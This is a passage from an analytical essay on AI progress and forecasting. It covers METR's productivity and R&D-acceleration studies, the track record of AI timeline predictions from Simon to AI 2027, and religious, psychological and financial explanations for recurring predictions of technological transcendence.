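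The results of controlled trials of programmers have also changed over time. In METR's first trial, in 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they had expected to take 24 percent less time. In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, but both results were compatible with no effect. Many developers had refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the work where AI helps most.

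METR's latest design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer AI helps more with one kind of research task. But the study was a pilot and did not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

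### Is progress speeding up?

The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to staff, internal data and unreleased models. Anthropic's index of its models' test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After weighing other evidence, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

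METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that rise, Anthropic would have reached a pace of 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, and the gap between the two figures shows how poorly people's sense of their own speed predicts the progress of a whole company.

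Outsiders cannot check the figure of 80 percent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about the step that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

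There are other explanations for the rise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers easy-to-check tasks and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. But Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump followed by the old rate of progress could fit the public models but does not fit the unreleased ones.

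OpenAI's figures show less acceleration. Its version of a similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's public version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17 percent higher, and the two indexes may not be strictly comparable.

AI could be contributing a lot to research even if the index rises at a nearly steady rate. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may be what keeps progress from slowing. For example, if progress would have slowed by 30 percent without AI, and AI made up the loss, AI would be a major factor even though the index still rose in a straight line.

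Even Anthropic's faster progress does not show that progress is speeding itself up. Naam reports that about five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. At a steady 14 points a year, the time horizon therefore grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months. If the index rises twice as fast from some date onwards, the doubling time halves once and then stays the same. In a self-accelerating process, the index's rise would keep speeding up even if growth in spending on chips and staff did not.

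There are hints of self-accelerating progress at Anthropic. METR found that AI's contribution had increased over the period and, with little confidence, that there was no major bottleneck for the next twelve months. But one year is too short to distinguish sustained acceleration from a one-time speedup. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also notes that people still choose research goals, check results and run the computers. The data strongly support high capability on work that can be checked. Faster progress is likely at Anthropic and unproven elsewhere, and self-accelerating progress remains a plausible hypothesis. None of these measurements isolates r, the returns to research, which would determine whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

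### The economy and slow diffusion

Stripe's own data support its claim about business. Kahn reports that incorporations through its Atlas service more than doubled from January and that new sign-ups rose by 50 percent in a year. The median new customer of 2026 was earning 50 percent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. But Stripe acknowledges that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it, so its customers are not typical of the economy. The Nasdaq Economic Institute analyzed US Census Bureau data and found a 20 percent rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. AI may be making it easier to start a business alone, but some of these founders may be people who can't find a job.

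National statistics have shown nothing as dramatic. The American economy grew by 2 to 3 percent each year from 2023 to 2025. Output per hour worked grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with a post-war average of a little over 2 percent. This growth is respectable but far below the 20 percent a year that Nordhaus took to mark an economic singularity. Because these figures end before Stripe's starting date, they are evidence against an earlier economic take-off but cannot rule out one that began in 2026. Stripe's founders imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size. The economy would take 78 years to reach that size at 3 percent annual growth, and about nine years at 30 percent.

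Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he was astounded when economists asked where AI was showing up in GDP. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had given an explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and how their employees worked. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. A breakthrough speeds up the first stage, but regulation, safety checks and habit still limit the last. They also doubt that AI can speed up research without limit, because much knowledge comes only from trying things in the world.

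Some of the 2026 evidence fits their account. Axios notes that companies have to redesign their work and employees have to decide when to trust AI. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade firms to hand over control. METR also found that models remain weak at open-ended tasks, which did not surprise Kapoor.

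Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads unusually fast because individuals can use a chatbot at work without waiting for their employer to reorganise. They also argued that an intelligence explosion could happen inside a few AI companies, which are the keenest users of their own products, even if hospitals and factories hadn't adopted AI. The resulting systems, they argued, could then help to overcome the obstacles elsewhere.

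The rapid growth in agent use at OpenAI supports that second objection. Both sides expect weak productivity figures at first, so their forecasts differ more for later years. If AI companies kept doubling their pace of progress for another ten years while the rest of the economy grew at its usual rate, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about diffusion but wrong about the limits on research. If national productivity growth rose several-fold within a few years, their comparison with electricity would be wrong.

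## How accurate have past predictions been?

The pioneers of AI expected human-level machines decades too early. Since 2016, AI researchers who answered surveys have more often predicted that AI would gain particular skills later than it did. In December 2024, their median forecast was that AI would take about thirty years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but it took less than two. Nobody can score predictions of the Singularity itself yet, so the evidence comes from forecasts of steps towards it and of other technologies.

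### Simon, Minsky and a disputed quotation

In a talk in 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made four forecasts for the next ten years.

| Simon's forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | The program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
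| A computer will write music that critics value | There is no clear date, but in 1997 an audience took a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | This has not happened |

The chess and mathematics forecasts came true about thirty years after the deadline, so they took about four times as long as Simon had allowed. Success at chess also meant less than some of the pioneers had expected, because Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else. According to Muehlhauser, they had believed that whoever worked out how to play great chess would have reached the core of human thought.

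In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". By 1980 they were not. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines could do all of them, so this expectation is consistent with a prediction of human-level AI.

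Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997, when computers still could not hold an ordinary conversation. In 1961 he had been more careful, writing that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime, which ended in 2016.

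The most extravagant forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, and one with "incalculable" powers within months of that. Minsky denied having said it, at the time and again in an interview in the 1990s. He remembered agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, though Muehlhauser found no record of such a view from before 1977. Darrach also misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald" and claimed that a robot barely able to get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months. He wrote that other researchers thought Minsky's dates wishful and predicted fifteen years instead, a forecast that was also wrong if they made it.

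Others in the field were less hopeful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Most early papers on AI gave no date at all. Optimists had more reason to give one, so the published dates probably make the field look more confident than it was.

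In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent only after more than 50. The first group was wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, so the largest group was the most accurate, unless the language models of 2022 count as adult-level intelligence. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, so we can't trace how expert opinion changed in between.

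### Ninety-five dates and one spreadsheet column

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined a much larger collection, 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95 were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

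A popular explanation for such a cluster is that twenty years is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far away for anyone to refute the forecast during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster weak evidence for this explanation. They also gave a more basic reason to distrust the dates, which is that people become good at judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI had never had that feedback.

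Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. They clustered at about the same number of years ahead as the rest, which is a reason to be wary of the rest. But the fifteen failures are weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. No human-level AI existed in 2012, so any prediction whose date had passed had to be wrong, however good or bad the forecaster was.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine formulated in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22 percent) fell within five years of the expected death, so the data do not support the law. But the test was strict, because it counted a date twenty years before the forecaster's death against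 the law, even though someone hoping for rescue would be just as happy with that date. The 12 matches are not evidence of wishful thinking either, because a sixty-year-old who says "in twenty years" for any reason will name a date close to their expected death.

The study's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That label covered experts who gave no reasons, but also non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had it, the number that Armstrong and Sotala had reported as coming from experts.

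Experts who used a model or an argument had therefore ended up among the non-experts. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared in both groups, since they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, had the "expert authority" label. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
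|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups differed, with people building general AI expecting it soonest, perhaps because they knew more, or perhaps because people who think it is a century away choose another career. After the correction, the cluster remained in every group except "everyone else", though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The correction didn't affect the wide disagreement or the argument about missing feedback, since neither depended on the faulty column.

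The collection also contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. Muehlhauser sorted a cleaned-up version with 65 forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Friends who have discussed a date for years are likely to give similar answers, whatever the evidence.

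### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid some of this bias because the organisers invite everyone who has published at certain conferences, including people who would never announce a date. Grace and her colleagues have run four since 2016. They asked when machines would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table gives the median answers.

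| Survey | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The two questions should have nearly the same answer, since a machine that can do every task can do every job, but in 2024 the answers were still 56 years apart. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares this to opinion polls in which a small change in wording changes the majority answer, because many people make up their answers on the spot. Many of the respondents worked on computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about the question before.

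Between 2016 and 2024, the predicted year for "every task" moved 19 years earlier. Under the rule that AI is always twenty years away, it would have moved eight years later. Most of the change came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers were reacting to progress more than anticipating it. Before then, their predictions had barely changed or had become more pessimistic. In a 2019 survey by another group, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), new participants gave 2060, while people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

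It is unclear in which direction the samples are biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives reason to suspect that they include too few. It reports that only 10 percent of those invited in 2024 replied, and that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

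The newest survey, conducted by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, is much smaller. It asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent thought such AI already existed and another 44 percent expected it within five years. About half thought it still required a fundamental breakthrough. The survey's definition is easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply, so the result does not show that the median has moved from 2042 to the next few years.

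### Skills that arrived early

Grace's surveys also included 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Many of these can be graded, and when Alexander did so in 2023, the answers from 2016 looked excellent. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later, and the researchers had correctly predicted 2023 for the essay.

The 2022 forecasts looked very inaccurate. Nine milestones had already arrived, all earlier than forecast. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, reached five that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They even expected AI to master poker in 2027, although it had beaten top professionals in 2019. Alexander suspects that the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck. If people say "about six years" to mean "hard but not impossible", they will give that answer in any year and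 occasionally be right. In the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between staying the same and staying equally far in the future.

However, the count of nine early and none late is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earliest date in the 2022 answers was 2024 and no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded them in 2023. The size of the errors is stronger evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as they did. Out of 32 milestones, about three such surprises would have been normal. But five of the nine came from a single product, so they are closer to one large misjudgment than to five separate ones.

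Researchers' predictions were least accurate for mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems chosen in 2000, each with a prize of $1 million. AI solved one in September 2026, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used its proof as their example of an achievement whose date nobody could sensibly predict, because it required an insight and not just more work.

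Some forecasters had seen this was possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had given a 7 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

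Todd also compared forecasts from 2025 with results up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but AI scored 94 percent that September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

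Only the heads of AI companies were typically too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. Forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So people underestimated what AI could do and how fast it would sell, but not how quickly it would change the economy.

Forecasting tournaments have been useful but unsteady. Alexander reports that forecasts about AI on the site Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule, but by less than forecasts on other subjects did. The site's predicted date for one version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason before falling again. Estimates from detailed models have also changed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford enough computing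 power to train an AI comparable to a human brain. Her median was 2052, and two years later she moved it to 2040.

### Grading AI 2027

The best-known dated forecast of recent years is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research at a leading company during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. Both can be true, because the most likely year might have only a 15 percent chance, with most of the remaining probability spread over later years.

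The AI 2027 scenario contains many numerical predictions so that people can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the actual pace of each quantity with the predicted pace. They estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and revised this to about 75 percent in July. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

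At 65 percent of the predicted pace, everything takes about one and a half times as long. Events predicted for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would instead come after 32 months, in late 2027. Those predicted for December 2027 would slip to mid-2029. This assumes that the pace measured in 2025 stays the same in the years when AI is supposed to be speeding up its own development, which no measurement from 2025 could confirm.

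The overall figure also depends on how the graders average. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, raises the mean from about 65 to 75 percent and the median to 84. The length of coding task that AI could finish was growing at 104 percent of the pace in the forecasters' central model but at only 66 percent of the pace on a chart they had published with an error in it, so the same progress could be called on schedule or a third too slow.

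Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. In an update at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By April 2026 his median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute this partly to faster progress and partly to a change in what he thought automated coding required. He had thought that an AI would have to finish tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he thought one year would be enough. In August the group switched its preferred measure from task length to the speed-up AI gives programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, argued that nobody knows what task length would amount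 to automated coding and that the speed-up is a better guide. These changes may well be improvements, but they make it harder to say whether the original forecast was right.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings at Anthropic put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected an AI researcher better than the best human teams to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

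Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's internal records. The length of real research tasks that agents could reliably finish grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied. The two assessments measure different things and could both be correct, since AI could speed up a company by doing many short tasks while staff still handle the long ones. But the assessment that found faster progress depends on METR's heavily redacted report. Progress by the end of 2027 will be a better test of the forecast than either assessment.

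### Forecasts of other technologies

Forecasts of technology in general show a similar gap in accuracy between computing and other fields. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000, including two-way pocket phones and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright assessed the list with a panel of judges in "What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?" (2002). Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by 2000, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

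Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing. When a component gets cheaper every year for decades, several different products become possible, and a forecaster only has to get the general direction right. The cost of lighting the night sky from orbit did not fall in a comparable way. This explanation favours Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware forecasts, but not the further prediction that the hardware will change human life.

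Shannon Fye and three colleagues looked for more general patterns in "An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts" (2013), which covers hundreds of published forecasts. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, such as asking experts, and forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for the distant future. Quantitative methods may have done better partly because of the technologies they were used on. People can only extend a trend that someone has been measuring, and steadily measured technologies tend to be the more predictable ones.

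Science-fiction writers have predicted the future better than one might expect. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy commissioned the research firm Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Somewhat under half of the predictions that Arb could judge turned out to be true. Many were about events decades away, so this is a respectable result if the predictions were difficult. As with Kurzweil's list, the score depends partly on which predictions are included and how generously they are graded.

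### What the scores leave out

The success rate of past predictions can depend as much on which predictions are collected as on the forecasters' skill. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and publicly grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, collects the "loudest" predictions instead. By August 2026 it counted one success and four failures, including Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a collection of them will make forecasters look too optimistic even if most were too cautious.

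A verdict of "failed" also hides the size of the error. The website counts as a failure the 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. By May 2026 AI was writing 80 percent of the new code at his own company. That does not rescue a forecast about code in general, but it is a much smaller miss than Simon's on chess. Dividing the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed makes such errors comparable:

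| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon in 1957: chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| *AI 2027*: quantities up to July 2026 | 1 year | about 1 year 4 months | 1.3 |
| Researchers in 2016: theorems for top journals | 50 years | 10 years at most | 0.2 |
| Researchers in 2024: a problem such as a Millennium problem | about 30 years | under 2 years | under 0.07 |

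The errors run in both directions, so nobody can correct a new forecast by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. *AI 2027* comes closest to 1, but it had the shortest horizon and relied on quantities that people were already measuring.

Unresolved predictions distort any score taken before the final deadline. Suppose that in 2020 people made a hundred forecasts that something would happen by 2040, and that fifty will come true, spread evenly over the twenty years. By 2030, 25 have come true and none can have failed, so the forecasters seem to have a perfect record. By 2040 their record is 50 percent. If they name the exact year instead, an early score makes them look too cautious. An event forecast for 2040 that happens in 2030 already shows excess caution, but overoptimism can't be shown until after 2040. Some of the recent evidence that people underestimate AI, including the result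 for the Millennium problems, has this bias because it is too soon for milestones to have arrived late.

A forecast may remain mostly unsettled after two years. One example is the essay *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight of the essay's major predictions and rated three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one failed. The failed prediction, the only one with a final verdict, was that freely available models would fade. The scorecard and an independent project, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, both state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for graders to change their criteria later.

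Forgotten predictions make past accuracy hard to judge, because nobody knows how many there are. People remember Simon's deadlines because they were bold and wrong, and Good's description of neural networks because it was right. Cautious statements such as Shannon's attract little attention whether they prove right or wrong. A fair record requires writing down all the predictions before anyone knows the outcome, as the survey organisers have done since 2016. Those records give much more support to short-range forecasts of measured quantities than to predicted dates for human-level AI, and they include no Singularity forecast whose outcome is known.

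## Why do predictions of transcendence keep recurring?

Etzler predicted a paradise by 1843, and Simon predicted that machines could do every job by 1980. Both were wrong, but people went on predicting that technology would soon transform the human condition. Some scholars think this expectation was inherited from Judaism and Christianity. Others point to common errors of judgment, or to the money that promises attract. Believers answer that computing and AI have been speeding up. A single prediction can have several of these causes. Kurzweil, for example, could have taken his dates from the price of computers and his hope of immortality from religion.

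### An inherited apocalypse

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western inventors had hoped since the Middle Ages to regain the perfection that Adam lost. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) listed three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. In these books, the human body learns slowly and soon dies, machines are about to create a better world, and people will enter it by uploading, or copying their minds into computers. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them, a high-tech version of Fedorov's plan.

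Geraci's best evidence that religion shapes such hopes comes from Japan. In Shinto, both natural and manufactured objects can hold sacred power. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes how Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, but he did not promise people an escape into machines. However, Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and the prediction has also reached Japan. Masayoshi Son, who runs Japan's SoftBank, has been forecasting the Singularity since at least 2017, though he studied in California and may have picked up the idea there.

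The three elements are also fairly easy to find elsewhere. The doctors who fought smallpox described a world of suffering, promised a better one, and changed people's bodies with a vaccine to bring it about. They were right, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Promises of immortality and resurrection are more distinctive. In "Software Immortals" (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared them with those of Maimonides, a medieval Jewish philosopher who wrote that the soul would enjoy a bliss nobody on earth could comprehend. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" likewise describes a joy that present-day humans "cannot fathom".

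Proudfoot also found a step in the argument that seems to rest on faith. Uploading lets people survive only if a person is a pattern of information, so that anything with the same pattern is the same person. On this view, if someone ran two copies of you after your death, both would be you and therefore the same person as each other, even if one lived on the internet and the other in a robot near a distant star. Kurzweil concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, but he still holds the pattern theory.

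The origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Some physicists disliked the idea because it resembled the creation story, but astronomers later detected the radiation left over from the hot early universe. Eden complained that critics use phrases such as "rapture of the nerds" to make the whole debate seem illegitimate instead of answering the arguments.

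Another common reply to the religious explanation is that many people who expect a Singularity fear it. This objection is weaker than it seems, because ancient apocalypses were also full of destruction, and *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies the religious reading to present-day AI. But in the ancient texts God punishes the wicked and saves the righteous. In the scenarios that worry most AI researchers, as Eden notes, the danger comes from machines indifferent to people, so nobody earns salvation. The religious explanation therefore fits Kurzweil much better than it fits Good, who thought the machines might exterminate humanity.

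### Plans that run late

Proudfoot suggests that the Singularity appeals to people partly because it relieves the fear of death, though she adds that this does not make the idea false. If that fear also determined the dates people predict, forecasters would tend to expect AI just in time to save themselves, but Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern.

Psychologists have much better evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they had predicted. The researchers also asked when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could,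 and only 18 finished by that date. The average leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer.

The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation was 0.77, so an adviser who knew about the bias could have corrected the dates fairly well. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experiences with their predictions. Outside observers made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long other people would take.

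AI forecasts show a similar split. The heads of AI companies have promised new capabilities too early, while outsiders, both superforecasters and the general public, have underestimated progress. But company heads also benefit from sounding optimistic, so the planning fallacy may not be the reason. It also can't explain why anyone expects superhuman machines in the first place. Unlike the students, who had written essays before and knew what a finished thesis looked like, people predicting superintelligence have no earlier examples to learn from.

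A good story can also make a prediction seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The estimates for both events together were about three times as high, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. A scenario of five steps, each 80 percent likely once the previous ones have happened, has a 33 percent chance of unfolding as told. Its ending may be more likely than that, since other routes could lead to it.

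### Promises that raise money

A technology that doesn't work yet has no customers, so its developers have to raise money on expectations. The editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) presented the research on such expectations. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argued that promises give these projects their momentum. Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist of technology who co-wrote the editorial, described how a promise becomes an obligation. Once funders accept that something is possible, researchers have to deliver it and competitors can't risk ignoring it. According to Joly and Le Renard (2021), promoters have to make a promise both credible and legitimate, which they do by presenting the technology as the solution to an important social problem.

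Biomass gasification went through this process more than once. Engineers heat wood or crop waste with too little oxygen to burn it, which produces a gas that can drive a turbine or be made into diesel. Interest grew in the late 1970s, when oil was expensive, and again later, when climate policy gave the technology a second purpose. In 2007 the leaders of the European Union's 27 countries made the promise part of a requirement by agreeing that biofuels should supply 10 percent of transport fuel by 2020, provided that "second-generation" fuels, such as diesel from wood, became commercially available. The German company Choren, whose investors included Volkswagen and Daimler, opened a plant to make such diesel in 2008. It filed for insolvency in 2011, before the plant had reached regular production.

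*Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) traced two such cycles of hype and disappointment, and a period of slower, more contested development. Expectations mostly followed changes in circumstances and, to a lesser extent, technical progress. *Democracy versus innovation* (2019) describes how promoters tend to blame a failure on too little money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready. These explanations leave out the possibility that the technology itself may have been the problem, so the failure does not count against the next promise.

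Fear may attract attention and money as well as hope does. The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. This is plausible for companies that advertise their product as dangerously powerful. But if hopeful and fearful statements are both treated as advertising, hardly anything a forecaster says could be evidence against Becker's claim. It would be easier to test as a prediction that warnings lead investors and governments to provide more money, since warnings could also scare them off.

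Financial motives cannot explain where the prediction came from, though they may explain why some versions spread. Butler, a sheep farmer, had no machine to sell, and Adams, a historian, didn't need a grant. Promises can also come true because people believe them. Chip makers used Moore's law to plan their research, and each company worked to keep up because it expected its rivals to. An observer in 1990 could have called this institutional hype, but would have been wrong to expect chips to stop improving.

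### Does disappointment follow hype?
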